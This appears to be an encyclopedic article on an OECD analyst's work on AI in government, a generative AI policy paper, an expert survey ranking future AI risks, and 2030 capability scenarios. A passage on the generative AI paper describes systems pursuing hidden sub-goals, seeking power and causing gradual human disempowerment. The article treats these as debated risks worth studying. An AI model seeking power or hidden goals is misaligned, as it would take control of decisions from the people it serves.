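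In *Governing with AI*, an eolas Magazine interview about the report, Zapata said that AI was "not an antidote" to low trust in government, but that using it strategically and responsibly could support some of the things that build trust.

### The 2026 update

The OECD (2026) credits 12 people, including Berryhill, with drafting its *Digital Government Outlook*. The acknowledgements don't list contributors by chapter, so his share of the AI chapter is unknown. That chapter uses the framework from 2025 and adds a survey of governments, which is a better guide to how widely governments use AI than the collection of 200 cases.

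The OECD found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. The share using it for internal processes had risen from 70% in the 2023 survey to 86%, and for public services from 67% to 75%. The share using it for policymaking had barely changed, at 36%. The set of countries differed slightly between the surveys, and Germany and the United States were missing from both. The newer answers cover practice only up to the end of 2024, about 18 months before the *Outlook* came out in June 2026.

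Generative AI looks more common in this survey than in the 2025 report. Sixty-four percent of countries use it for at least one purpose, most often to help public servants draft text or find information. The two findings are compatible because a country needs only one such system to be counted.

The survey also found that all the countries had some form of guardrail, but only 14 of 36 required a risk assessment before putting a system into use, and 11 audited systems afterwards. Only eight gave citizens a way to provide feedback or complain. So if governments focused too much on preventing harm, as the OECD complained, they did so mostly in their policies and not in their checks on working systems.

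Countries were still weakest at measurement. Half said evidence of potential savings or efficiency informed their decisions to adopt AI, but only 10 of 36 reported measuring the impact of any AI system they used.

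## Generative AI and the survey of future AI risks

Berryhill's reports on AI in government cover systems that public bodies choose to use. At the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, he also worked on systems that companies were releasing to everyone, and on what more advanced AI might do to society. He had moved there by September 2023, according to meeting records.

### The paper on generative AI

In May 2023 the G7 asked the OECD to contribute to the Hiroshima AI Process, a new series of international discussions on AI. The OECD held an online meeting of experts at the end of that month. According to the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), the experts' ideas included letting regulators, researchers and auditors test powerful models before release, and requiring developers to provide evidence that a model works and that they have limited its harms. In written contributions, some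 people warned that broad laws could stifle innovation, while others suggested compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities.

*Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, a working paper by Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill published on 18 September 2023, set out the problems that governments would face. Karine Perset headed the Observatory. The paper was signed, so its opinions are those of Berryhill and his two co-authors.

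The near-term risks of generative AI concerned information, copyright and work. Generative models learn from huge collections of text and images, and can repeat the prejudices in them. They also make mistakes, and people can use them to produce disinformation aimed at particular groups. It was unclear whether copyright law allowed companies to train models on protected works without permission, and who, if anyone, owned what the models produced. According to the OECD's summary of *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, the occupations at highest risk of automation account for about 27% of employment. That figure measures exposure to automation, and the summary also notes that AI can create new tasks and jobs.

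To address these risks, Lorenz and colleagues wanted governments to support ways of monitoring and verifying AI-generated content, clarify who owns it, and help workers learn new skills. Verification depended on technology that did not yet work well. One example is watermarking, in which developers build a hidden pattern into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) noted Lorenz and colleagues' view that watermarks and detection software had limitations and might not be enough for future challenges. It also cited research that had found no reliable way to detect AI-generated content.

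The authors feared that existing problems would build on one another in the longer term, because people's use of today's systems supplies data for training later ones. *Risks and Unknowns*, an OECD web page on generative AI, gives an example in which poor synthetic content spreads online, developers train new models on it, and those models produce more.

The authors also discussed "emergent behaviours", tendencies that a model's developers did not foresee. For instance, a system might pursue hidden sub-goals or seek power because doing so helps it achieve its main objective. The most alarming outcome in the summary is "collective disempowerment", in which people gradually lose control over decisions. The summary describes the research behind these concerns as fiercely debated, so this part of the paper is better read as a case for studying the risks than as a forecast.

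### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The OECD had already begun to study such questions. It held a small closed workshop on emerging AI risks as part of an initiative on global existential risks (OECD, 2023), and its Expert Group on AI Futures first met on 13 July 2023. The group had 54 members from at least 21 countries, according to the OECD. Its three co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Attendees at the first meeting included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, policy staff from OpenAI and DeepMind, and people from civil society groups such as Access Now.

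Members disagreed from the start about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that equals or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Some wanted to discuss its possible effects, including existential risks, while others gave more weight to the immediate effects of narrower systems. In the group's concept note, the OECD described a "broad consensus" among experts that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI. That looks too strong for this group. In June 2024, members still disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent concept, and several thought it already got too much attention (OECD, 2024).

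### How the survey worked

The survey was meant to turn this range of views into priorities. The OECD drew up a list of possible future risks, benefits and solutions from its own research and earlier discussions, and members commented on the draft. The final list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members began rating them in August 2023, and Berryhill presented the main results to the group on 18 and 20 September. The OECD summary of those sessions explains the method but leaves out the results, because late responses were still changing them.

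Members gave each item two scores from 0 to 10. The "importance" score measured how important it was for governments to focus on the item, given the size and probability of its possible effects. A 6 meant important but not among the most important issues, an 8 meant among the most important, and a 10 meant the most important of all.

"Actionability" meant how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make if they had the political will. The OECD suggested thinking 10 to 20 years ahead. A score of 0 meant governments could do nothing meaningful, even together. A score of 5 meant they might succeed partly, or only with unusually large resources or a high level of global cooperation. A score of 10 meant they were nearly certain to remove almost all of a risk, achieve a benefit or put a solution in place.

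The same importance score, such as an 8, could represent a likely, moderate harm or an unlikely catastrophe. The actionability score excludes political will, which may be the main obstacle in practice.

The OECD placed each item on a chart with four quadrants. It later renamed three of the quadrants, and the original names are in brackets here.

| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
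| **High importance** | Heightened attention needed ("dedicated attention needed") | Policy opportunities ("low-hanging fruit") |
| **Low importance** | Not high priority ("not worth it") | Nice to haves |

It also calculated the variance of the scores to measure how far members disagreed. An invented example is the risk that criminals will clone voices so well that nobody can trust a telephone call. Suppose half the members give it 10 for importance and half give it 6, so the mean is 8 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 4. Everyone gives it 3 for actionability. If the quadrants meet at 5 on both scales, the item falls under "heightened attention needed". It would have the same position on the chart if every member had given it 8 for importance, but the variance would be zero.

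### What the experts thought of it

The experts generally liked the survey's design, though some thought it might be too long for a wider audience. The summary includes no reply to that point. They also worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority, when it only meant that members expected a problem to be hard to solve. The OECD promised to make the distinction clear in its reports.

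Hamish Hobbs, of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, used the survey's early results to describe desirable and undesirable futures, from which the group would develop scenarios. He drew on items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. This kept the exercise focused on things governments could influence, but left out important problems that looked hard to solve.

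Some experts thought members had favoured ideas they already knew. They saw signs of this in the strong scores for some AI safety items and the somewhat higher importance given to risks than to benefits. They suggested a handful of visions of the future to help people think beyond the familiar. The OECD replied that later work would narrow its focus and rely more on hypothetical scenarios. Experts also said the survey did not adequately cover the speed of change, since a society can adapt more easily to a gradual shift than to a sudden one of the same size. The OECD planned to cover timing in a separate forecasting exercise.

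Proposals for studying disagreement included repeating the survey later to see whether anyone had changed their mind. The OECD said that it would consider this and that members could review drafts to check that it had described their debates fairly.

### The report of November 2024

By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024. It set out ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten priority policy options, and reviewed what governments were already doing about them.

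The catalogue EconPapers lists the OECD as the only author of this institutional report. Berryhill's presentation of the survey is well documented, but it isn't established who drafted the report. He may have been one of the drafters, since the work came from his team. The acknowledgements of a separate OECD paper on steering AI list him among colleagues who gave comments, but that doesn't show whether he helped draft this report.

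*AI’s potential futures*, an OECD summary of the report, gives the three lists in the order below. Entries in the same row are not connected.

| Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific progress | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses ("red lines") |
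| Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure of key information |
| Help with global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Less dangerous competition |
| Better production and distribution of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Research on AI safety |
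| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| Empowered citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and weak accountability | Preventing excessive concentration of power |
| More transparent, accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

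Inequality is in two of the columns because AI could either reduce it or make it worse, depending on who shares in the gains.

"Misaligned objectives" refers to the difficulty of giving a system goals that fully match what people want. The OECD's example is software that reviews job applications, learns from past hiring decisions and repeats their discrimination. The OECD warned that harms could grow as systems become more autonomous, with "possible catastrophic consequences". Two experts could therefore both rate this item highly, one because of biased hiring and the other because of a possible catastrophe.

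Races give companies and countries a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would be safer going more slowly. A company that tests for longer may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind a rival. The OECD wanted governments to cooperate on global safety standards. Experts at the September 2023 meeting had disagreed about whether nuclear treaties were a useful model for this. One objected that AI's harms are invisible and woven into society, and others replied that radiation is invisible too. The survey's definition of actionability also covered only like-minded countries, which makes it a poor guide to a race between countries that distrust each other.

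Liability rules determine who pays when AI causes harm. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour, for example, the patient might blame the doctor, the hospital or the developer. The OECD argued that clear rules would reduce uncertainty for developers, businesses and consumers, but a call for clarity doesn't settle the harder question of how to divide responsibility among them.

Red lines are limits that AI developers or users may not cross. In its summary, the OECD calls for explicit bans on uses that could severely infringe human rights or that are prone to misuse. DataGuidance's *International*, a news item on the report, uses more cautious wording, in which governments would "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" certain systems. The difference matters because a badly drawn ban can also stop useful applications, as one expert pointed out when the group met on the day the report came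 out. The OECD recorded the expert's suggestion to study how to prohibit harmful practices with fewer unintended effects.

### What a ranking of opinions can show

The survey is good evidence of what a varied group of specialists thought governments should focus on. Unlike a list of ten, the variance scores help to separate shared concerns from averages that hide a dispute. At the November 2024 meeting, one expert recommended publishing the whole distribution of answers instead of seeking consensus.

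The scores are not probabilities. The members were not a random sample of experts or the public, and they could rate only the items on the list. The OECD's summary describes all ten chosen risks as "present today", which is surprising for an exercise about the future. This fits the complaint that members preferred familiar ideas, though present risks may also have been the right ones to choose.

In 2024, the OECD's foresight unit tried to fill one of these gaps by preparing an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind. It planned to ask experts how likely particular developments were and compare their answers with those of people with good forecasting records. Another possible improvement is a larger panel, which makes the average less dependent on a few people, although the result is still a measure of opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and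 colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants usually answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between.

Such a ranking is also hard to test against later events. The OECD's first listed risk is cyberattacks, which it expected AI to automate and make possible for less skilled attackers. The list includes no prediction of their number or timing. A rise in AI-aided attacks would support treating them as a priority, but it wouldn't show that they should rank above, say, surveillance.

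### Scenarios to 2030

At the November 2024 meeting, members decided that scenarios were what the group could do best, and proposed some about how AI's capabilities might develop. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers that subject. Its six named authors include Perset but not Berryhill, and the acknowledgements don't mention him. The paper therefore continues work he had helped with, but is not evidence of his views.

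The authors combined published research, interviews, foresight methods and projections of past trends to describe four possible states of AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need a lot of help. If progress slows, they become useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues at its recent pace, they can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people in most or all abilities, although robots still largely lag behind.

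The authors considered all four scenarios plausible and assigned no probabilities, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. A government can therefore use the scenarios to test a plan, but not to decide which future to expect. For example, a training programme that teaches staff to check an AI assistant's work might suit the slower scenarios but be inadequate if AI can run whole projects by itself.

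Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025. AI has continued to improve rapidly since then, which rules out a plateau at roughly that level, though progress could still stall at a higher level before 2030.
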